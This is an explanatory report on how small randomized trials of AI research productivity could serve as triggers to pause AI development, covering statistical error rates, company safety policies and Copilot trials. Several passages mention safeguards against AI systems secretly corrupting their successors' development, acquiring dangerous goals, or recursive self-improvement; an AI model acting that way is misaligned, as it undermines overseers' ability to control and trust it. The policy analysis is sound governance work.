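# Small trials of AI productivity as signals to pause: how often they would miss a real doubling of research speed or report a false one

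## How a trial's result becomes an alarm, and the two ways it can be wrong

Some AI governance proposals and company safety policies would slow or halt AI development once AI roughly doubles the speed of AI research. Such a commitment is a trigger, a rule that requires a developer or government to pause, slow down or add safeguards when a measured result reaches a threshold. One possible measurement is a randomized trial in which a few dozen people work with and without AI. The trial's estimate has a margin of error, so chance alone can put it on the wrong side of the threshold. How often this happens depends on the trial's precision and on the rule for turning the estimate into a decision.

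These trials measure speedup, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speedup of 2x means the task takes half as long with AI, 1x means AI has no effect, and below 1x means AI slows people down. Speedup on single tasks differs from the pace of progress, which is how much a laboratory's models improve per year. Researchers who finish every programming task in half the time may still wait just as long for a training run, so a 2x speedup on tasks does not necessarily double the pace of progress.

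### What a productivity trial does

People who choose when to use AI will tend to use it where they expect it to help, so comparing their AI-assisted work with their other work mixes the effect of the tool with the difference between the tasks. Random assignment removes this problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of study as a randomized trial that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on some outcome. Researchers can assign people, so that each participant works either with or without AI throughout, or assign tasks, so that each participant does some of both.

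METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used the second design in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they already maintained and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task, and they reported the hours they spent. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. The programmers could still choose not to use AI on tasks that allowed it, so the trial measured the effect of permission to use AI, which can be smaller than the effect of using it.

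Policy researchers often call such experiments human uplift studies, and governments and developers increasingly use them in safety decisions. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run them. The 16 studies discussed in the interviews had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues warn that a poorly designed study may create false confidence that a system is safe or lead to unnecessary restrictions on a useful one. A well-designed study can also cause either error if it has too few participants.

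### Why the comparison uses logarithms

Averaging the ratios of task times with and without AI can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, depending on which time is divided by the other. For example, if two tasks each take an hour without AI, and with AI one takes half an hour and the other takes two hours, the speedups are 2x and 0.5x. Their plain average is 1.25x, which looks like a gain. Dividing the time with AI by the time without gives 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, but now AI appears to make work take 25% longer.

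Taking logarithms before averaging removes the contradiction. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and that of 0.5 is −0.693, so their average is zero, which converts back to 1x whichever way the ratio is written. This works because, as Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025) explain in *Analyzing lognormal data*, effects on quantities that cannot fall below zero, such as durations, usually multiply. A doubling and a halving are then equal and opposite changes, though on the ordinary scale the doubling covers twice the distance. The log speedup is the natural logarithm of the speedup. It is 0 for no effect, 0.405 for a speedup of 1.5x and 0.693 for a doubling.

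Becker and colleagues worked on this scale. Their main analysis fits the equation

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

to the tasks, where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the programmer's advance forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The forecast is there to absorb differences in difficulty between tasks, which would otherwise add noise. The coefficient β is the average change in log time due to AI, so the log speedup is −β. They estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, which is a speedup of 1/1.19, or 0.84x, and a log speedup of about −0.17.

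### Standard error, interval and the spread between people

If METR had run the same trial again with new coin flips, it would have got a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between one trial's estimate and the average estimate over many such repetitions. To compute a 95% interval, researchers take the logarithm of the estimate, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert both results back from logarithms. A trial that estimates 2x with a standard error of 0.08 has an interval from 1.71x to 2.34x. With a standard error of 0.15, the interval is 1.49x to 2.68x, and with 0.30 it is 1.11x to 3.60x.

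These intervals extend further above 2x than below it, as they should. *Sample Size Requirements for Studies of Treatment Effects on Beta-Cell Function*, a paper on diabetes trials, notes that limits computed using the logarithm of a ratio cover the true value more accurately than symmetric limits around the ratio itself.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the "95%" describes the procedure over many uses. If researchers compute such intervals repeatedly, 95% of them will contain the true value, provided that sampling is the only source of error. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not. If the trial recruited the wrong people or its participants misreported their hours, the 95% no longer holds even for the procedure.

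People also differ in how much AI helps them. The between-person spread, τ, is the standard deviation of people's true log speedups. If the average speedup is 2x and τ is 0.4, about two thirds of people have speedups between 1.3x and 3.0x. This spread limits what a small trial can show about people outside it, because a sample of 16 may happen to include many who gain a lot, and giving each person more tasks doesn't fix that. Whether a published standard error includes this uncertainty depends on whether the researchers imagine repeating only the coin flips or the recruitment as well. When Becker and colleagues recomputed their interval by resampling programmers and then tasks within programmers, it was somewhat wider. A trigger that concerns a laboratory's whole research staff needs this wider kind of interval, unless the trial includes all of them.

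The spread also makes "average" ambiguous. Converting the mean log speedup back gives the speedup of a typical person, while the plain average of everyone's speedups is higher because a few large gains pull it up. If the typical speedup is 1.8x, τ is 0.5 and the individual log speedups follow a normal distribution, the plain average is 2.04x, so the same group is below a 2x threshold by the first measure and above it by the second. *Back-transformations in random-effects meta-analysis* shows the same discrepancy in studies of a tuberculosis vaccine. The direct conversion puts the risk of disease in the vaccinated at 0.49 times the risk in the unvaccinated, and the average that allows for the spread between studies puts it at 0.57 times. Kelly and colleagues ask trials of AI to report the variance of individual effects, τ², which at least lets a reader compute both figures. All speedups below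 are typical speedups, converted from the mean log.

### Four rules for turning an estimate into a decision

A trigger can be wrong in two ways. Its miss rate is how often a trial fails to set it off when the true speedup is at or above the level that should set it off. Its false-alarm rate is how often a trial sets it off when the true speedup is below that level. Power is one minus the miss rate, and a figure such as 80% power is meaningful only for a stated true effect and decision rule.

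The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed judging a rule by its long-run errors. They offered hypothesis testing as a guide to behaviour that would control how often errors occur over repeated use (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*). Ronald Fisher treated a test result as a measure of the evidence in one particular case. Much of applied statistics blends these views and is worse for it. A trigger fits Neyman and Pearson's view, because it commits someone in advance to act in one way or another.

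Four rules cover most of what a drafter might mean by "pause if AI doubles research speed". Let θ be the true log speedup and s the standard error of its estimate, and assume the estimate is normally distributed around θ, as Becker and colleagues do for theirs. Each rule then sets a cutoff that the estimated log speedup must pass to trigger a pause.

| Rule | The trigger fires if | Cutoff for the estimate | Chance of firing |
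|---|---|---|---|
| Any-speedup | the whole 95% interval lies above 1x | 1.96s | Φ(θ/s − 1.96) |
| Point-estimate | the best estimate is 2x or more | 0.693 | Φ((θ − 0.693)/s) |
| Proof | the whole 95% interval lies above 2x | 0.693 + 1.96s | Φ((θ − 0.693)/s − 1.96) |
| Precaution | the whole 95% interval does not lie below 2x | 0.693 − 1.96s | Φ((θ − 0.693)/s + 1.96) |

The last column is calculated from the third, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An estimate passes a cutoff c when it exceeds the true value θ by more than c − θ, or (c − θ)/s standard errors, which has probability Φ((θ − c)/s). For the any-speedup rule, c is 1.96s, so the probability is Φ(θ/s − 1.96). The other rows work the same way. With very few participants, the normal curve is slightly too optimistic because the standard error is itself an estimate, but the correction is small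 compared with the differences between the rules.

With three standard errors and three true speedups, the chances of firing are these:

| Rule | True speedup | s = 0.08 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-speedup | 1x | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| | 1.5x | 99.9% | 77% | 27% |
| | 2x | about 100% | 99.6% | 64% |
| Point-estimate | 1x | about 0% | about 0% | 1% |
| | 1.5x | 0.02% | 3% | 17% |
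| | 2x | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Proof | 1x | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| | 1.5x | about 0% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| | 2x | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Precaution | 1x | about 0% | 0.4% | 36% |
| | 1.5x | 5% | 52% | 84% |
| | 2x | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

A trigger meant to catch a doubling of research speed gives a false alarm if it fires when the true speedup is 1x or 1.5x, and it misses if it does not fire when the true speedup is 2x.

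The any-speedup rule most resembles ordinary scientific practice, where a result counts once it is "statistically significant". It is a poor detector of doublings. When the true speedup is 1.5x, its false-alarm rate rises from 27% to 99.9% as the trial becomes more precise, because a precise trial detects the 1.5x and the rule doesn't require a larger speedup. Greenland and colleagues criticize significance tests in general for the same reason, noting that even a very minor effect can be statistically significant in a large study.

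A noisier trial is less likely to trigger an alarm under the proof rule and more likely to trigger one under the precaution rule. Even if the true speedup were 3x, a trial with a standard error of 0.30 would trigger an alarm under the proof rule only 27% of the time, against 99.9% with a standard error of 0.08. Under the precaution rule, a trial with a standard error of 0.30 gives a false alarm in 36% of cases where AI provides no speedup. A developer that would rather not pause therefore has a reason to run a small trial under the proof rule and a large one under the precaution rule. This incentive to run large trials seems a real advantage of the precaution rule, though the rule would cause a good many needless pauses if large trials turn out to be impractical.

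None of these percentages is the chance that a particular alarm is false. Greenland and colleagues list reading them that way as a common error, and a hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that, before the trial, the true speedup has a 10% chance of being 2x and a 90% chance of being 1.5x, and that the trial has a standard error of 0.30. Under the point-estimate rule, 5% of all such trials would raise a true alarm (half of the 10%) and about 15% would raise a false one (17% of the 90%). Three in four alarms would then be false, even though the false-alarm rate is 17%.

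### "Not significant" does not mean "no effect"

When a 95% interval includes 1x, researchers usually report that AI had no statistically significant effect, and readers easily misread this as "no effect". The any-speedup rows show that if AI truly doubles speed and the standard error is 0.30, 36% of trials will produce an interval that includes 1x. Greenland and colleagues write that even large effects may be "drowned in noise" when a study is small.

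How a result is reported affects how often people make this mistake. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In work with Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, and 13% did so when they saw it as an interval. The interval helps because it shows which effects the trial has not ruled out. An estimate of 1.5x with a standard error of 0.30 has an interval from 0.83x to 2.70x, which is compatible with AI slowing people down and with AI more than doubling their speed. The precaution rule raises an alarm on this result and the any-speedup rule does not. At this standard error, the same is true of every estimate between 1.11x and 1.80x.

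A trial provides evidence that AI has *not* doubled speed only if its interval lies wholly below 2x. This is the only result that doesn't raise an alarm under the precaution rule. Related methods, called equivalence tests, can show that an effect is smaller than a stated size. Kelly and colleagues suggest considering them when the hypothesis is that an effect is nil or small.

The guidelines from Kelly and colleagues also recommend p < 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05 for new claims about the impact of AI, which cuts the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5%. This is sensible for a young field worried about publishing effects that do not exist, but adopting it without thought for a trigger would do harm. It raises the any-speedup cutoff from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors, so with a standard error of 0.30, the chance of missing a true 2x speedup rises from 36% to 69%. Scientists conventionally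 treat false positives as worse than misses, and whoever writes a trigger has to decide whether that still holds when the miss would be a real doubling.

### At the threshold, and the indifference zone

The 2x rows for the point-estimate, proof and precaution rules are the same in every column. When the true log speedup is exactly 0.693, the term (θ − 0.693)/s is zero for every value of s, leaving Φ(0), Φ(−1.96) or Φ(1.96). A trial with ten thousand participants therefore misses a speedup of exactly 2x as often as a trial with sixteen. Both miss it half the time under the point-estimate rule, 97.5% of the time under the proof rule and 2.5% of the time under the precaution rule. Under the point-estimate rule, two identical trials of a true doubling would disagree half the time even if neither team made a mistake.

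Adding participants makes the chance of an alarm change more sharply around the 2x threshold, but false alarms just below it remain common unless the trial is very precise. At a true speedup of 1.9x, the point-estimate rule gives a false alarm 43% of the time with a standard error of 0.30 and 26% of the time with 0.08. Reducing that to 5% would require a standard error of about 0.03. That much precision is hard to justify, because someone willing to tolerate 1.9x can hardly regard 2x as a disaster.

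A trial's designer can address this problem by stating in advance which errors matter. An indifference zone is a range of true speedups around the threshold within which either decision is acceptable. Outside the zone, the designer sets limits on the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. A larger trial lowers both of these rates, but not the error rate at the threshold itself. Kelly and colleagues give similar advice when they tell researchers to decide what size of effect would matter in practice before analysing the data.

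A zone from 1.5x to 2.67x extends equally far above and below 2x on the log scale, so under the point-estimate rule the false-alarm rate at the lower edge equals the miss rate at the upper edge. Both rates are 0.02% with a standard error of 0.08, 3% with 0.15 and 17% with 0.30. Using this zone means accepting that the rule will miss a true 2x speedup half the time and a fair number of 2.3x speedups, which someone who regards a doubling as dangerous may refuse to do.

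That person can put the upper edge of the zone at 2x and leave the lower edge at 1.5x, with the cutoff at 1.73x, halfway between them on the log scale. This halves the distance from the cutoff to either edge, and both error rates rise to 4%, 17% and 32% in the three trials. Or they can keep the precaution rule, which holds misses at 2x to 2.5% in any trial, and check how often it gives a false alarm at 1.5x. With a standard error of 0.08 the false alarm rate is 5%, which many would accept. With 0.15 it is 52%, so a true speedup of 1.5x would set off the alarm about half the time. For this zone and these tolerances, the trial therefore needs a standard error of about 0.08, and the number of people required depends largely on τ.

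## The twofold thresholds that a trial would have to inform

The existing rules closest to "pause if AI doubles research speed" mostly concern the pace of progress rather than the speedup on tasks. Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a twofold threshold that triggers safeguards and reports, but a delay only in some circumstances, and it doesn't mention trials. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a note for the research organisation Forethought, proposes a pause at a doubling unless strong protections are in place, with trials helping to inform the decision. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used other measures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, wants thresholds that would shift resources away from risky research, but leaves the numbers to later analysis.

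### What has to double under Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for automated AI research that Anthropic could reach in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically for reasons that probably involve the automation of research.

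For the second route, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve. The new rate must be double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

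A doubling here means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline rate. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the same period would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Progress multiplies, as task times do, so doubling the pace doubles the logarithm of the gain.

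The baseline has changed since the February 2026 version, which referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic reworded this in April because readers could take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which it had not intended. The choice of baseline can decide whether progress counts as doubled. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but AI may already have been helping in that earlier year.

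The policy gives no confidence level. Automation need only be a "plausible" cause, and further acceleration must seem "likely", but the policy states no standard of evidence for the doubling itself. Anthropic could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same uncertain estimate, depending on whether it applied something like the proof rule or something like the precaution rule.

From October 2024, an older version required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold, and an inconclusive measurement was not enough to make that case. Under the current text, Anthropic has to determine that a doubling has happened or is coming, which an inconclusive measurement does not seem to be enough to establish.

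Anthropic also applies the threshold to individual models in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases. Its assessment of a model can differ from its assessment of the company. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, and a day later told investors that the company had met it because of what it expected from future models.

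### What Anthropic would do at the threshold

Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' tendencies systematically, and publish reports on this work, with at least one outside expert reviewing the reports.

Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole go further, with each developer at this threshold making a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It also recommends similar arguments about malicious insiders and about models that have acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

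Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead, meaning that it has or will soon have a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then delay as needed until it could make the strong safety argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. Anthropic would then delay as needed until its own protections matched theirs. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

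The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, ultimately decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. A trial that found a 2x speedup would be one piece of evidence for them to consider, but would not oblige them to stop development.

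### Davidson's proposal to pause at a doubling

Davidson regards AI as very dangerous once it could make a laboratory's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress means improvement from better algorithms, data and tools rather than from more computing power. A laboratory that had been halving the computing power it needed for training every 12 months would then halve it every four.

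The alarm comes earlier, at 2x, to leave time to react. It goes off if three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, happens within 18 months, plausibly because of AI. For the laboratory in the example, that means reducing its training requirements eightfold in 18 months. Davidson chose a long period so that a brief lucky streak would be less likely to cause a false alarm. If AI is highly likely to be the cause, he would accept one year's worth of progress in six months.

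This alarm could come too late if AI suddenly became much better at research. Davidson therefore adds another warning sign: AI can do many research tasks without human help. A laboratory might test a model on ten tasks and set the pass mark low enough that a model that failed would be very unlikely to triple the pace of progress. This resembles the precaution rule, because the laboratory has to rule out the dangerous case to avoid an alarm.

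Under Davidson's proposal, a laboratory should pause development if either sign appears, unless it already has protective measures. These include security that can withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, safeguards against AI systems secretly corrupting the development of their successors, and a responsible outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions. The laboratory itself takes the measurements and decides whether a warning sign has appeared. Davidson calls the proposal a rough research note and has limited confidence in its conclusions.

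Davidson's scheme uses trials in two situations. In the first, software progress has doubled, and a trial and a staff survey can help settle whether AI is the cause and show outsiders the basis for the judgement. Davidson expects the answer to be fairly obvious to people inside the laboratory. In the second, a model has passed the task test but the laboratory doubts that it would speed up research much. The laboratory could then pause, give a few employees access to the model and run a trial. If it decides to continue, it should reconsider that decision every month for six months and choose a new test or trial whose result would cause another pause.

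In this second use, the trial helps decide whether a pause can end, so a miss lets development resume when it should not. The main text of Davidson's note sets no sample size or confidence level, so a laboratory could run a small trial, find no significant speedup and resume work even though AI had doubled research speed. Under the precaution rule, the pause would continue until a trial was precise enough to rule out a doubling.

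### Other companies' levels and IFP's pacing

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical" requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would need stronger security at High, and at Critical it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes these decisions with advice from an internal safety group.

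The Critical level is therefore a pause rule, but it applies at five times the earlier pace, not twice. The High level is closer to what a productivity trial can measure. However, the trial would have to compare AI help with help from a human engineer, and a measured doubling of speed would not by itself show that the two kinds of help were equal. Neither definition specifies a trial or a confidence level.

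OpenAI was revising this framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The following month it proposed international standards with shared measures of progress towards AI self-improvement and human oversight rules that trigger an immediate review (InfoCom, 2026, *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI*). National governments would decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI also opposes fully autonomous self-improvement until developers can do it safely (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

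The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a level for machine-learning research that is reached when the use of AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The definition gives no multiple for the acceleration and no years for the historical baseline. Reaching the level mainly leads to stronger security for the model, and the company's own governance bodies decide how to respond.

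IFP's proposal responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a threshold were crossed, the government and companies would consider moving people and computing power from risky automated research to safety work, protection against AI-related harms or wider use of existing AI. Even then, progress could still be much faster than today. IFP does not think current automation justifies such a step, and does not ask anyone to commit to particular guidelines yet. It also wants companies to publish many measures of automation, from how often people intervene in AI's work to researchers' own impressions, but does not list randomized trials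 among them.

### Why doubling the speed of tasks does not double progress

A trial measures the speedup on the tasks its participants do. Suppose those tasks take up a share p of working hours without AI, and AI speeds them up by a factor s. A job that took one hour now takes (1 − p) hours for the unaffected work and p/s hours for the rest, so

speedup of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI doubles the speed of work that fills 60% of the hours, the whole job runs 1/(0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43 times as fast. The remaining 40% limits the gain to 2.5x even if AI does its part instantly. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

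| Share of hours AI speeds up | Whole-job speedup if those tasks go 2x | Task speedup needed to double the whole job | Highest possible whole-job speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33x | out of reach | just under 2x |
| 60% | 1.43x | 6x | 2.5x |
| 80% | 1.67x | 2.67x | 5x |
| 90% | 1.82x | 2.25x | 10x |

The share has to be measured from hours worked without AI. Once AI has doubled the speed of the tasks in the 60% example, they take only 0.3 of the remaining 0.7 hours, or 43%. A researcher who surveyed staff at that point and put 43% into the formula would get a speedup of 1.27x instead of 1.43x.

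Researchers' work is also only one input to progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement while computing power grew as before, algorithms would improve ninefold and the combined gain would be 27-fold. The overall pace would be 1.5 times as fast, because the logarithm of 27 is 1.5 times the logarithm of 9. Doubling the overall pace would take an 81-fold gain, so algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three times their usual pace.

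With these illustrative numbers, Anthropic's twofold threshold would correspond to Davidson's threefold danger level, and his twofold warning sign would correspond to only 1.5x on Anthropic's scale. The match is not exact because their baselines differ, but copying "2x" from one rule into the other would still substantially change the level that triggers the alarm.

Combining the two steps gives a rough idea of what a 2x trial result might mean. If AI doubles the speed of 60% of the work and algorithms improve in proportion to the work done, algorithmic progress runs at 1.43x its usual pace and overall progress at about 1.21x. For overall progress to double, researchers would have to do their whole job three times as fast. This is impossible if AI speeds up only 60% of their hours. If it speeds up 80%, it would have to make the tasks in those hours 6x faster.

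Progress may respond less than this if faster researchers just spend longer waiting for computing power, or more if AI contributes better ideas or runs useful experiments that nobody would have had time for. A trial that times people on a fixed list of tasks would miss both effects, so the 1.21x is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

A trial compares work with and without AI in the same period, while Anthropic's policy compares current progress with an earlier or expected rate. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI has restored it. AI has then doubled the pace of progress, but the laboratory is moving no faster than before. In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic explained that it would not count such a case, because a steady trend may continue without accelerating.

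A task trial can therefore best inform the condition about cause. If a laboratory's progress had doubled and a precise trial found that AI barely changed how fast its researchers worked, automation would be a less plausible explanation for the doubling. The policy gives no figure for how large a speedup would make automation a plausible explanation, so anyone using a trial this way would have to choose one before seeing the result.

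### Whether to set a number in advance

Anthropic's experience supports setting a numerical threshold. In February 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, Anthropic acknowledged that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The people who make such assessments work for a company that may lose money and its competitive position if it delays. Choosing a number and a method of measurement beforehand leaves them less room to explain away an unwelcome result and lets outsiders check whether they followed the rule. The number alone offers limited protection, since Anthropic kept the twofold figure but revised the definition around it in April and again in July.

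Concrete numbers may also make political agreement easier. IFP points out that some disagreements about slowing AI research come from different predictions about how much acceleration is possible. Someone who expects little acceleration gives up little by accepting a restriction that applies only above a high threshold, so people with different forecasts may still agree to it.

The main argument for relying on judgement is that measurements arrive late. Zinner quotes Anthropic's admission to investors that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Trial results are also late, because participants need time to complete their tasks and the laboratory may have a better model before they finish. People using judgement can consider what the next model will probably do. When Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations in October 2024, it argued that they could miss emerging risks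 or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

A false alarm could also do harm. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he instead proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable successors.

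A developer can still delay a model on its own judgement. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to meet a higher safety standard, although no safety incident had prompted the decision. But the delay was voluntary, and outsiders cannot count on Anthropic to make the same choice when the commercial cost is higher.

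The case for a numerical trigger is stronger when the required response is mild. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences, and a productivity trial could supply one. If an alarm only required an outside review or a larger trial, a developer could reasonably use the precaution rule and accept frequent false alarms.

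## The GitHub Copilot trial: a measured doubling that larger studies did not repeat

As early as 2022, a trial measured more than a doubling of productivity from an AI tool that did little more than suggest code as programmers typed. Larger studies of similar tools later found much smaller gains. The early trial may have had a lucky sample, which a larger trial would fix. Or its task may have suited AI unusually well, in which case a larger trial with the same task would still overstate the gain.

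### One web server, 95 programmers

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of GitHub Copilot, which then ran on an OpenAI model called Codex. The researchers recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and randomly assigned 45 to work with Copilot and 50 to work without it. Most of the programmers were aged 25 to 34 and came from India or Pakistan, and they averaged six years of coding experience. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

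Every participant wrote the same program, a toy web server in JavaScript that turned a text request into a text response and never had to handle a real network connection. They began with a skeleton of the code and could see the twelve tests the program had to pass. They earned between $20 and $160 for finishing, depending on their speed. The clock ran from when they copied the starting files until their code first passed every test.

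Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, or 55.8% less time. The 95% interval for the reduction ran from 21% to 89%, with a p-value of 0.0017. The paper does not make clear whether 35 people finished in each group or 35 in total, but 35 in each roughly fits the completion rates, which differed by 7 percentage points. In that case, the comparison covers 70 of the 95 recruits. Because it includes only finishers, it could be biased despite random assignment. For example, if slow programmers were more likely to give up without Copilot, the trial understated how much Copilot helped.

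### How 55.8% becomes 2.26x

A task that takes 55.8% less time takes 0.442 times as long, so the speedup is 1/0.442, or 2.26x. Peng and colleagues describe the result as "55.8% faster" and also as a 55.8% increase in productivity. Someone who took either phrase literally would get 1.56x and conclude that the result fell well short of a doubling, although output per hour had risen by 126%. A trigger therefore has to specify whether its threshold refers to time saved or output per hour.

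The interval converts to speedups from 1.27x to 9.1x. It extends 34 percentage points on each side of the estimated time saving, but the speedup range is lopsided because each extra point saved raises the speedup by more as the saving approaches 100%. This trial would have triggered an alarm under the point-estimate rule but not under the proof rule.

Even the point-estimate alarm may have depended on four programmers, all in the group without Copilot, who took more than 300 minutes. Peng and colleagues found that their results held up without these four, but removing them could more easily change whether the speedup reaches 2x than whether Copilot helps. If 35 people finished in the group without Copilot, removing the four lowers its average to less than 143 minutes and the speedup to at most 2.01x. If the four averaged more than about 305 minutes, the speedup falls below 2x. Analyzing log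 times would also have reduced their influence, but the paper reports only plain averages.

### Smaller gains in larger studies

The 55.8% figure became a common reference point. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) started from it in a wider analysis of AI and productivity. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, calls it the anchor of the early evidence and reports that every later extension to a broader population found a smaller effect. But the consulting firm McKinsey found similar savings in an experiment on more than 40 of its own developers, and *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which Copilot users completed tasks 42% faster, a 1.73x speedup if that means 42% less time.

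Google ran a more closely comparable trial in the summer of 2024 (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*). The researchers adapted the web-server task to be more like daily work at the company. The 96 participants, all Google software engineers, had to edit ten existing files containing 474 lines of code and add a service that recorded messages in Google's internal storage. Half of them used three AI features that Google had built for its own staff.

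The engineers took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 minutes without. After adjusting for differences such as seniority and daily hours of coding, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, a speedup of 1.27x with an interval from 0.97x to 1.67x. The trial was precise enough to rule out a doubling on its task, but not to establish that AI helped. The comparison without adjustments was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so under the any-speedup rule, the alarm would have depended on which analysis the researchers chose.

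*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot, and the researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

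That is a large standard error for nearly 5,000 people. Many developers completed no pull requests in a given week, and many who received access did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on those who took up the offer, roughly by dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in their use of Copilot. This magnifies the noise along with the effect. At the electronics manufacturer, whose experiment had 3,054 developers, the estimate was 54% more pull requests with a standard error of 43 points. The confidence interval extends to 138% more, so that experiment alone could not rule out a doubling of output.

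| Study | People | Outcome | Result | As a ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 recruited, about 70 finished | Time on one task | 55.8% less | 2.26x (1.27x to 9.1x) |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 | Time on one task | 21% less | 1.27x (0.97x to 1.67x) |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 | Pull requests per week | 26% more | 1.26x (1.06x to 1.46x) |

### Time saved and tasks completed

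The last row of the table counts pull requests, unlike the first two. If programmers work the same hours on tasks of the same size, completing 26% more tasks means each takes 1/1.26 of the time, a saving of 20.6%. But the count would understate the speedup if programmers spent the time they saved on other work, and overstate it if they split their work into smaller pull requests.

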